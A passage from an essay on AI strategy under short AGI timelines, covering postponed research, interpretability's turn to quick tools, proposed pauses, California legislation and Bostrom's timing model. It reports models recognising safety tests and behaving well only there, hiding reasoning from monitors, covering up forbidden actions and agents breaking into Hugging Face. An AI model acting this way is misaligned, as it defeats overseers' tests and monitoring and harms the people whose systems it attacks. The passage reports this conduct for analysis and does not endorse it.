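That answer works well for a gradual change but less well for an abrupt one. Some developers may switch, perhaps within a single generation, to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, leaving monitors with no written reasoning to read. DeepMind's team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but prefers to wait because it is too unsure what the models will look like to study the problem productively.

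Safeguards that don't depend on how the model works are the most likely to survive a change of paradigm. Restricting a system's access, keeping logs it can't alter, and giving a named person the power to stop it would be useful with any design. Methods for reading its reasoning or internal activity would have to be worked out again if the design changed. Planning for early arrival doesn't disadvantage the safeguards that work with any design, because a company can set up access limits and logs quickly.

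### Questions to leave for later

Some work may be unnecessary now because better-placed people, or AI systems, will be able to do it before it is needed. A group of AI strategy researchers made this argument in 2026. They think AI will eventually multiply the world's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. A paper written now on a question that matters only after that point may save later researchers very little effort. The group would therefore assume that questions about later stages can wait, unless there is a reason to work on them now.

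On this view, researchers should mostly postpone work on how to divide distant galaxies, legal systems for living alongside superintelligence, and detailed terms for deals with advanced AI. They should keep studying how the early transition will unfold, whether AI makes a coup possible soon, and which checks on power will stop working. They should also work on a few foundational questions that take many successive steps of thought, since adding AI workers later might not speed these up much. They should still make a brief first attempt at the questions they postpone, in case postponing them is a mistake.

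Ord agreed that the prospect of later work matters but thought it shouldn't rule out whole topics. Suppose there is a 50% chance that later workers will do over 100 times as much on a question, making today's contribution nearly worthless, and a 50% chance that nobody adds anything. Working on it now is then worth about half as much as it would be if no later work were coming. The best topic in one category is often more than twice as good as the best in another, so a researcher may still be right to choose it despite the lower value. If the chance of later help is 90%, the value falls tenfold, and far fewer topics are still worth choosing.

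He also calculated that, if returns are logarithmic, the field as a whole should do half as much work on a question with a 50% chance of being overtaken as on an equally important one that nobody else will answer. It should do a tenth as much on a question with a 90% chance, which is still much more than a token first attempt.

The disagreement was about how confident anyone can be that AI help will arrive. Ord doubted that the chance often exceeds 90%, because people outside AI companies may not have access to the best tools, the answers may be needed earlier than expected, and AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. One of the researchers replied that some questions are further off than that, and compared working on them now to someone before the industrial revolution worrying about strategy for space. They also pointed out that work done as insurance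 should be designed for the cases where AI help doesn't arrive, though neither side knew whether those cases are easier or harder to influence than the others.

Thinking may be easy to postpone, but building the equipment and supply chains needed to defend against engineered pandemics isn't, and neither is building the trust that a coalition needs. A hundredfold increase in research capacity wouldn't make either of these anywhere near a hundred times faster.

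### Giving AI researchers a half-finished agenda

Theoretical research seems to lose the most from the heuristic, because it might take people decades to make it practical. In a short LessWrong post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued that it should keep its priority anyway, because even a very incomplete agenda could guide AI systems once they start doing alignment research. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about which directions are promising. Nesov singles out decision theory and agent foundations, which study what it means for any system to have goals and choose well. Work on monitoring and control is more likely to be useful without AI systems having to finish it.

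Nikola Jurkovic replied that this changes which theory is worth doing, because AI agents will pursue an agenda only if the people or systems directing them take it seriously. Researchers should therefore build credibility and explain how the work would help. They should also position themselves to supervise AI agents, and leave engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. Another commenter thought company leaders would matter less, because outside researchers could use publicly available models. That depends on companies continuing to sell access to their best models and having enough computing power to spare for outsiders, which other commenters doubted.

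The sharpest reply estimated that short timelines make such research about a tenth as useful. A half-written theory is better than none, but it might point the AI in the wrong direction, and the same hours could go to safety work on existing systems or to policy.

Suppose an unfinished slow project keeps a share *s* of its value if AGI arrives first. The threshold is then

*V* = (*mp* + 1 − *p*) / (*smp* + 1 − *p*)

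Taking the critic's factor of ten as *s* = 0.1, the threshold at *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 3 falls from 4 to about 3.1. If the agenda kept half its value (*s* = 0.5), the threshold would fall to 1.6. At *p* = 0.2, raising *s* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold only from 1.75 to about 1.3. So Vladimir_Nesov's argument matters most to people with short timelines, provided that *s* is large. The value of *s* is probably larger for a precisely stated conjecture, whose proof people or software can check, than for a philosophical essay, so theorists who expect an early handover should write down open problems exactly and say what would count as solving them. As with any handover, the AI system also has to be trustworthy first.

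### Interpretability changes course

Interpretability research has quick and slow forms. In December 2026 Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had shifted substantially towards the quick ones over the previous year. The long-term aim had been to explain a model completely by breaking it into understandable parts and showing how they work together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

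Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains what went wrong. Researchers first hoped to find a neuron for each concept, such as one that was active only when a model processed text about cats. In 2023 they had more success mapping concepts to combinations of neurons. By 2024 and 2025 these maps looked much worse. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. When researchers used the maps for practical jobs such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did at least as well.

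Google DeepMind had announced a year earlier that complete explanation was no longer its main aim. Its team wanted work that would be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five. But it said it would favour frequent practical tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because researchers fool themselves without such tests. The heuristic therefore explains only part of the shift. Disappointing results explain much of the rest, and would have counted against the old agenda on any timeline.

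DeepMind's favourite example came from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it was good at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the direction by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and it worked at least as well as the elaborate feature maps.

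Lindsey's December update gives several reasons for the interpretability team's new focus on work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Lindsey adds that interpretability could help developers predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Outside the interpretability team, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

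Some of the quick tools look promising. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model apparently recognised a test without saying so. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey says monitors based on such tools now run in production but aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

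The team still does some basic science on how models think and how training generalises, but it has given up its concentrated effort to explain whole models. That effort was the most direct route to the strongest kind of safety case, in which researchers understand a model well enough to certify it. A tool that turns a model's internal activity into plausible sentences can reveal a hidden motive, but it can't show that the model has no others.

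DeepMind and Anthropic may also have begun to turn away from complete explanation of neural networks at an unlucky time. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the main evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles", which separate a neuron's positive activity from its negative activity, have one main job. If that holds up, complete explanation is more feasible than it looked at the time, and there is less reason to study the packing of concepts, which DeepMind had suggested as basic research that might outlast current models. Some people at OpenAI called the work historic, while several interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thought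 it was an important advance but not a sign that anyone would soon solve interpretability.

Critics of the turn towards quick results would see this as typical. One argued that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. DeepMind's team granted that it might be sacrificing breakthroughs and thought some of the field should keep pursuing them. It expected curiosity to attract enough researchers to that work without encouragement. A defender of the turn added that most progress comes from incremental engineering.

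By the break-even rule, Anthropic's decision is reasonable for Anthropic. Its staff think AI may soon automate much of their research, which means a high *p*, and their quick work is more valuable because they can study unreleased models and real incidents that outsiders never see. Neither reason applies as strongly to a university or a small company. Researchers can do Goodfire's kind of work without Anthropic's access, because anyone can download Qwen3-32B, but they need a funder willing to pay for several years of research that AGI may overtake.

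## If there is no time to prepare, should the aim be to slow AI down?

Researchers choosing between quick and slow projects treat the time left before AGI as fixed, but people can also try to change it. Some preparations, such as protecting model weights from a hostile state, would take years. If AI systems take over AI research in 2027, no research project will complete those preparations in time, and gaining time may be more useful than doing more research.

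Toby Ord had written that people working on the AI transition already hedge strongly against AGI arriving early. A commenter on his *Broad Timelines* thought they hedged badly, doing too much alignment work and too little to lengthen timelines. The commenter argued that the sooner AGI arrives, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment beforehand, which weakens the case for working on it. The commenter had also seen almost no research on how people would solve AGI's other problems on short timelines, and the best answer they could find was a pause.

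Simple arithmetic gives some support to trying to slow AI down. A delay gives everyone working on safety more time, while an extra researcher adds only their own work. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on AI safety and 50 of them spend a year campaigning for a six-month delay. The delay would give the field 500 extra person-years of work. Campaigning is therefore better than the 50 person-years of research it replaces if it raises the chance of the delay by more than ten percentage points. This assumes that researchers are as good at campaigning as at research, which many aren't, but it also leaves out what governments and companies could do with the extra time.

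Short timelines also leave less time to achieve a slowdown, which weakens the argument for aiming at one. A legislature can take as long to pass a law as a company takes to build a monitoring system. Slowing AI down is the better aim only if somebody can do it before AGI arrives, so the argument depends on the specific ways to do it and how long each would take.

### Jurkovic's three routes

In his post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, published at the end of 2024, Nikola Jurkovic advised readers to join the few places that would influence events and to do everything faster. He mentioned pausing mainly as a fallback for companies that couldn't make an adequate safety case, and he doubted that outsiders without money or standing would have much leverage.

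The sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), makes slowing AI down the main goal. Jurkovic puts the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He thinks that in a substantial share of cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment while its AI systems are improving rapidly, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months, between May and November 2027.

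He sees three promising routes. People could persuade AI companies to slow down together without government involvement. They could lobby California for a law or executive order. Or they could lobby Congress and the Trump administration, but only if there is an incident in the next six months roughly ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on something that won't produce results in time, and should probably switch to one of these.

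He advises technical researchers at outside organisations mainly to lay the groundwork for a pause by measuring AI progress, how far companies have automated their research, and how they divide their computing power. He also wants them to investigate incidents, misalignment and hidden capabilities from inside the companies, to establish how large the risk is. He says company employees should give these investigators all the access and staff time they need. METR's study of Anthropic is an example of such work, though parts of it were redacted because the company controlled the evidence.

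Jurkovic would still have some people work on alignment and control, especially of the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway. This would include trying to make companies spend more on safety and keep their models' reasoning readable.

This advice depends heavily on his timelines. Mother Jones reports that even people who fear AI takeover generally agree that such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

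### What people want to slow

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 has the widest support and makes the mildest demand. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, count more than 1,300 signatories from every frontier AI company in the United States. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but the letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Fist and Khan support preparing for pacing through "low-regret" measures that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown.

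Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period in Amodei's proposal would slow a fast takeoff much more than it would slow companies now. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and can't use the waiting time for other development. Waiting 60 to 90 days would then slow it by a quarter to a third. If automated research shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would slow the company by two-thirds to three-quarters. Ninety days might be long enough to test a model and repair the monitors, but not to protect its weights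 from theft by a state.

According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This condition fits the readiness test because the pause would end when the safeguards were ready, whatever the date. Somebody would have to decide when they were ready, and the pause would probably last years.

The AI Futures Project would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Under its Plan A, AI development would continue within limits until the mid-2030s, then pause at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, explain that countries would cap economic growth at one doubling a year by trading a limited supply of permits for computing power. The proceeds would pay for a dividend to citizens, since only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37. The pause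 could last indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and he doesn't expect people to solve it in time.

A speed limit also requires a way to measure progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed using progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control of AI through better monitoring. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Limiting only computing power would leave a lot of progress untouched, since better algorithms would still give threefold growth in Anthropic's example of a normal year.

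### How soon a law could work

California is the government best placed to act quickly. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel that would let state officials shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research, and that the state could cap that share.

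None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin thinks any measure to delay full automation of AI research has to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, though the strongest rules might still not get enough votes. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If the new governor, Xavier Becerra, called a special session in January and it finished in March, a cap could apply from about June.

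In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) adds that an executive order, emergency powers or a measure attached to the budget might also be fast enough. Moses was surprised by Jurkovic's estimate that only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California. Under the invented figures above, 15 people would need to raise the chance of a six-month delay by only three percentage points to do better than a year of research.

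However, when Becerra welcomed the recommendations, he didn't mention the cap on automated research, the part Wiblin most wants to keep. Companies might relabel AI research to avoid the cap, so the definition matters. They might also sue, claiming that the law restricts free speech or reaches outside California. They couldn't easily avoid the cap by leaving the state, because they can't relocate all their researchers within months.

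Congress faces a higher barrier because overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so even a united party would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties like. For example, Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they can stop China from stealing their model weights. This conditional pause would require companies to close one of the largest gaps in readiness.

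The times in this table are rough judgments, and they assume that the route succeeds.

| Route | What it needs | Earliest likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Companies slow down together | Agreement among the leading companies, and a way to check that they comply | Weeks or months |
| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | Voluntary adoption, or a federal law | Months if voluntary |
| California cap, by urgent law or special session | Two-thirds of both houses, or a governor who calls the session; a definition of AI research; funded evaluators | Mid-2027 |
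| California cap, by ordinary law | A simple majority | January 2028 |
| Federal pause | The president's signature, or 290 House and 67 Senate votes | Months after a major incident; otherwise perhaps 2029 |
| Plan A | An agreement with China that each side can verify | Years |

It's possible to slow AI down within Jurkovic's window, but only by methods that have never worked before. Plan A can't help if AGI arrives in 2027 unless companies or governments first gain time in some other way.

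### Competitors and China

The obvious objection to slowing down is that a careful developer who stops will lose its place to a careless one. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports a global pause but wants people to prepare for failing to get one. If that happens, he thinks the careful companies should pause together for as long as their combined lead over the nearest careless rival lasts. He thinks they should pause as late as possible, so that they can use nearly superintelligent AI for alignment research. If a company with a six-month lead stopped today, it would spend those six months with only today's weaker models to help.

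Alexander therefore opposes demands that companies, their employees and countries stop unilaterally. He thinks doing so would give up the backup plan for a tiny increase, if any, in the chance of a global pause. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that quitting in protest obviously helps. He also thinks his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they appear.

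Alexander's argument is strong against one company stopping alone, but much weaker against companies stopping together, as in Jurkovic's first route, or a Californian cap that binds them all. Alexander's backup plan also requires a company to recognise the last safe moment and to have kept its weights secure. Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that China is already stealing American companies' weights. If so, the companies may have no lead over China to use up.

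An agreement with China would remove much of the problem. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, and that this is more plausible than people assume. Xi Jinping's statement that AI must be "secure and controllable" is one of a few encouraging signs. But an eventual agreement may come too late if AGI arrives next year. Until there is one, American companies can safely slow down only for as long as they stay ahead of their Chinese rivals, and nobody outside China can measure that lead well.

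### Badly made pauses

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* recounts a conversation with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, that made the writer, who supported pausing, more wary of it. Antra argued that countries and companies gain more by cheating on an AI pause than on a weapons treaty, because a secret AI system can be useful every day and a secret nuclear weapon has little everyday use. Antra also doubted that regulators could prevent secret training for more than three or four years. Even a pause that held could do harm, since politicians might find it nearly impossible to end and AI systems might come to treat humans as adversaries.

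The author replied that a pause could work if people planned its incentives carefully in advance, but that political operators could more easily distort an unplanned one. The author still considered Plan A a reasonable starting point.

If antra is right about the three or four years, Plan A is in serious trouble, because it depends on limits that last a decade or more. That estimate doesn't rule out a six-month slowdown, but the worry about politicians still applies, since a law meant to last six months may be hard to repeal.

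Badly written rules are already a practical concern. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, reports that proposed wording for federal licences might prevent METR and Apollo Research from becoming official evaluators. One draft condition would require evaluators to be for-profit. The post also recommends having an ambitious bill ready, because legislators may pass something large soon after a serious incident. Whoever has a bill ready then will have a lot of influence over whether the pause is well designed.

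Ending a pause can also be dangerous. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms during it, AI capabilities can jump suddenly when training resumes. Ord warns that squeezing five years of progress into one could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise prompt people to improve safety. His argument supports slowing down, but it also applies to a company whose first training run after a pause makes up all the missed progress. It would be safer to raise the limits in steps, with tests at each one.

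### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then waiting

Slowing down also delays AI's benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these benefits against the danger, counting only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching at once is better than never launching when

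(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Few people want to give up superintelligence forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety work gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe, *P*. People face a constant yearly chance of death *m*₀ before launch and a much lower one, *m*₁, after it succeeds. Waiting another year then raises life expectancy as long as

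fall in *P* over the year > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

The right-hand side is roughly the share of people who would die during the year but would have lived if the launch had gone ahead and succeeded. With *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, a planner facing a 50% risk should wait only while safety work reduces that risk by at least 1.2 percentage points a year.

If safety work cut that 50% risk by 1% of its current level each year, the planner should launch at once, because waiting would achieve too little. If the work cut the risk by 10% a year, the best delay would be about nine years. The best delay falls to about four years at a rate of 50% and to less than two years at 90%, because the risk soon becomes small. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with long delays only when safety progress is slow or intermediate.

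The constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. It implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.75%, or 170,000 deaths a day. At the actual rate, a planner facing a 50% risk should wait as long as safety work lowers that risk by at least about 0.3 percentage points a year, a quarter of the earlier figure. A six-month delay would lead to about 31 million deaths, or 0.4% of people alive today, if AGI would otherwise have saved everyone who died in that time. The delay would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of AGI killing everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points.

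Under many assumptions, Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* puts the pause at perhaps weeks to months. Like Alexander, he wants to save the delay for the end, because safety work should go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study.

Counting only existing people's life-years leaves out future generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that including them could justify very long delays if the delays lowered existential risk. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Someone replied that caring about one's children is a reason to wait, while caring about one's parents is a reason to hurry.

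If AGI arrives in 2027, Bostrom's late pause and Jurkovic's early one could begin in the same few months. Their advice differs mainly on what to do before then. Following Bostrom's advice requires knowing when AGI-level capability has arrived and being able to stop everyone at that point, which nobody can do yet. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. So on his view too, building the ability to pause is useful, even for someone who doesn't want to use it yet.

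### Does advocacy need a forecast?

The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause on frontier AI, thinks it is a mistake to focus so much on when AGI will arrive. They argue that the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that a pause would help whether AGI comes early or late. They also think a strategy that changes with every new forecast was probably too fragile. They have seen people abandon projects that might have had their greatest impact in 2029 and lose months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse.

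One respondent agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought they should plan with the whole distribution of possible dates. They also argued that most people who will make the important decisions don't yet believe powerful AI is close, and that careful forecasts have helped persuade some of them. The campaigner thought forecasts caused panic and invited quibbles. The respondent answered that a specific forecast can also shake people out of a vague feeling that nothing can be done.

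The campaigner is right that the demand for a pause need not depend on the forecast, but the best way to win one does. Suppose, as an invented example, that an ordinary California law has a 50% chance of passing and an urgent one has a 20% chance. Only the urgent law would take effect in time if AGI arrives in 2027, and a slowdown is worth three times as much in that case. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, the ordinary law has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the urgent law has 0.2 × (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 0.32, so the ordinary law is slightly better. If the chance is 50%, the urgent law is better, with 0.40 against 0.25.

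The campaigner's warning about abandoned projects is also useful to people who do forecast. Mowshowitz wrote in November that a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027, and also if it fails when 2027 passes quietly. Campaigners who bring an urgent bill to Sacramento can reuse the draft for an ordinary law if they can't get two-thirds of the votes.

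## What does the heuristic cost if AGI comes late?

Much of what people do because they think AGI is close is hard to reuse if it comes late, although a campaigner can turn an urgent bill into an ordinary one. What counts as late depends on the plan. For someone who has arranged everything around 2027, even 2031 is late, and the AI Futures Project's November forecast gave roughly even odds that AGI would not arrive before 2028. If AGI does come late, forecasters may lose credibility, and governments may be stuck with laws that assumed it would come sooner. Safety organisations may regret compromises they made with people who have since lost power. Some slow projects will never have started, and the people who hurried may be worn out.

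### The year in the title

*AI 2027* is the clearest case of a forecast tied to a year. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said the team wrote it because no good scenarios followed events all the way through. The title uses the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but at publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

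AGI may be unlikely to arrive even in the year a forecast rates most likely. Ord's *Broad Timelines* points out that Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast peaked in 2028 but gave AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by then, with the rest of the probability spread thinly over the following decades. Forecasters who name the peak year of such a forecast should expect to look wrong about three times in four, even if the forecast is sound.

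At the end of December 2025 the team published a new model with later dates, and newspapers reported it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's version as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, neither of which was clear from the headline. In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* had a headline saying that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027, then changed his mind and moved the deadline. The scenario didn't put the end of the world in 2027, since even in its worst ending AI doesn't kill everyone until 2030.

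In a correction published four weeks after the model, the AI Futures Project objected that several outlets had treated 2027 as a confident prediction and had compared the old most likely year with new medians or model outputs. Some had also attributed the model's default dates to Kokotajlo, when those dates used Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had become about two and a half years later, at the end of 2030, and Lifland's about three and a half years later, at the start of 2035. Comparing the 2027 in the title with the 2034 that newspapers gave for superintelligence would suggest a delay of seven years.

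It is hard to say how much this damaged the forecasters' credibility. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction", but he was not a supporter who changed his mind because of the delay. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told the Guardian that the more AI develops, the more people see that the world isn't science fiction. That judgment is about imminent AGI in general, and a delayed date makes it easier to reach. Naam, who thinks the forecasters' charts are badly misleading, still describes the forecasters as honest and says many of their predictions have been stunningly accurate.

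The dates then moved earlier again, and in November 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Anyone who last read about him in January would think he had withdrawn the warning. His new statement also puts more of his reputation at risk than the title did, because the year was an illustration in 2025 and is now what he expects.

### Was the year a mistake?

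The team has given several reasons for choosing 2027. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, since the team preferred one person's judgment to a committee's. His median was 2027 when they began writing, and by the time it moved to 2028, the draft was nearly finished and changing the dates would have been tedious. One co-author thought it was fine to build a scenario around the most likely year, as long as that year fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers were open about it.

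A reader still thought the team should have chosen 2029 or 2030, because even 2030 sounds very soon to the public and the scenario would have stayed relevant for longer. Another reader defended 2027 by comparing it to planning a project. A person who expects a job to take six months might list steps that add up to only four, because the other two are for delays they can't name in advance. A step-by-step story also leaves out such delays, so it tends to place events too early.

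A sharper critic from within AI safety said the title "AI 2027" sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo now thinks that, of the titles he favoured, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better, though its proposed web address also contained "2027". The best defence came from somebody who considered the team's timelines too aggressive. They argued that people won't hold the title against the team if AI has progressed so far by the end of 2027 that nobody regards it as a normal technology, and that otherwise calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped much.

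That is probably right about the title, but other people's reactions matter besides those of the team's critics. Ord warns that people may dismiss the wider community along with the forecasters. He says academics may hear a named year as a median, while most people hear it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027. For people who don't think in probabilities, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Campaigners could still defend that statement in 2029.

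Vague warnings have a drawback too, because nobody can check them. Kokotajlo had an audience for *AI 2027* partly because his 2021 scenario, which included dates, got much of the next four years right. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was very unlikely to come true, but still gave the company some credit for making it.

### Policies that only make sense early

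In March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025) that he had so far advocated only policy measures that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived. He wanted governments to pay for independent testing of AI models, track AI's effects on the economy, and support chip factories and power generation, and he wanted developers to invest more in security. But he worried that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case he thought these measures would almost certainly not be enough.

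The stronger measures could all backfire if AGI came late. Extreme security at AI companies would make work there unpleasant and slow, and the companies might abandon the extra security after a few years. Mandatory testing by outsiders before release would add friction and might provoke the kind of backlash that met SB 1047, California's proposed AI safety law, in 2024. Loudly demonstrating a particular misuse of AI might give somebody the idea of trying it. It might also persuade officials that such misuse was imminent, and if nothing happened, they would be harder to persuade next time.

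One critic found it ridiculous that a company founded on the idea of not fuelling a race would worry about rules slowing technological progress. Others replied, more fairly, that Clark had been arguing for taking the drastic measures more seriously.

Twenty months later, one of Clark's regrettable measures, compulsory outside testing, looks much less regrettable. His fellow co-founder Amodei now wants it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that developers can fail to contain even today's models. In 2025, a law requiring such tests would have been a gamble on AGI, but legislators can now justify it by past events. Those who want to avoid regret can therefore ask whether a measure would have helped with an actual incident, since they can defend such a measure without a forecast.

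In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the Institute for Progress tries to turn this caution into a rule. It recommends 23 "low-regret" measures, each of which should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. The measures should also target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They shouldn't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

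For example, they want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, which would come to $840 million over ten years. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, the government would still have had a decade of expert advice on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biology. Other measures include better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and prizes for technology that could verify an international agreement.

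They also propose a way to avoid fixing a policy too early. The government would specify in advance which automated research is dangerous, and would encourage companies to move people and computing power away from it only after they crossed that threshold. The rule would impose little burden until then. Its weak point is the threshold, because people can disagree about whether a company has crossed it, as they already do about whether Anthropic's progress has doubled.

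It is also not always clear which measures are low-regret. The list includes tighter controls on exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, to preserve America's lead. Ord uses export controls as an example of a policy that may look bad if AGI comes late. By 2035, China would have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and might be ahead. Ord says the White House considered this when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. If the controls only delay China, they are most valuable when AGI is close. If they eventually make China stronger, they are not low-regret, because their benefit depends on AGI coming early.

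### Compromises with people in power now

A safety organisation that expects AGI in 2028 has good reason to stay on friendly terms with today's leading companies and the current US administration, since they will probably still be in charge. It might keep a criticism private in return for access, or support a weak bill because the sponsor is powerful. If AGI comes in 2035, two presidential elections will have passed, and some of those companies may have failed. The organisation would then have to deal with new people who remember which side it took.

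Ord therefore advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please those now in control. This advice still allows cooperation. What METR learned inside Anthropic will be useful whenever AGI arrives, and its freedom to disclose the redactions protects its reputation with the company's future critics. An organisation that had agreed to stay silent in exchange for access would have little benefit left from the deal in 2035.

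### Work nobody starts, and people who wear out

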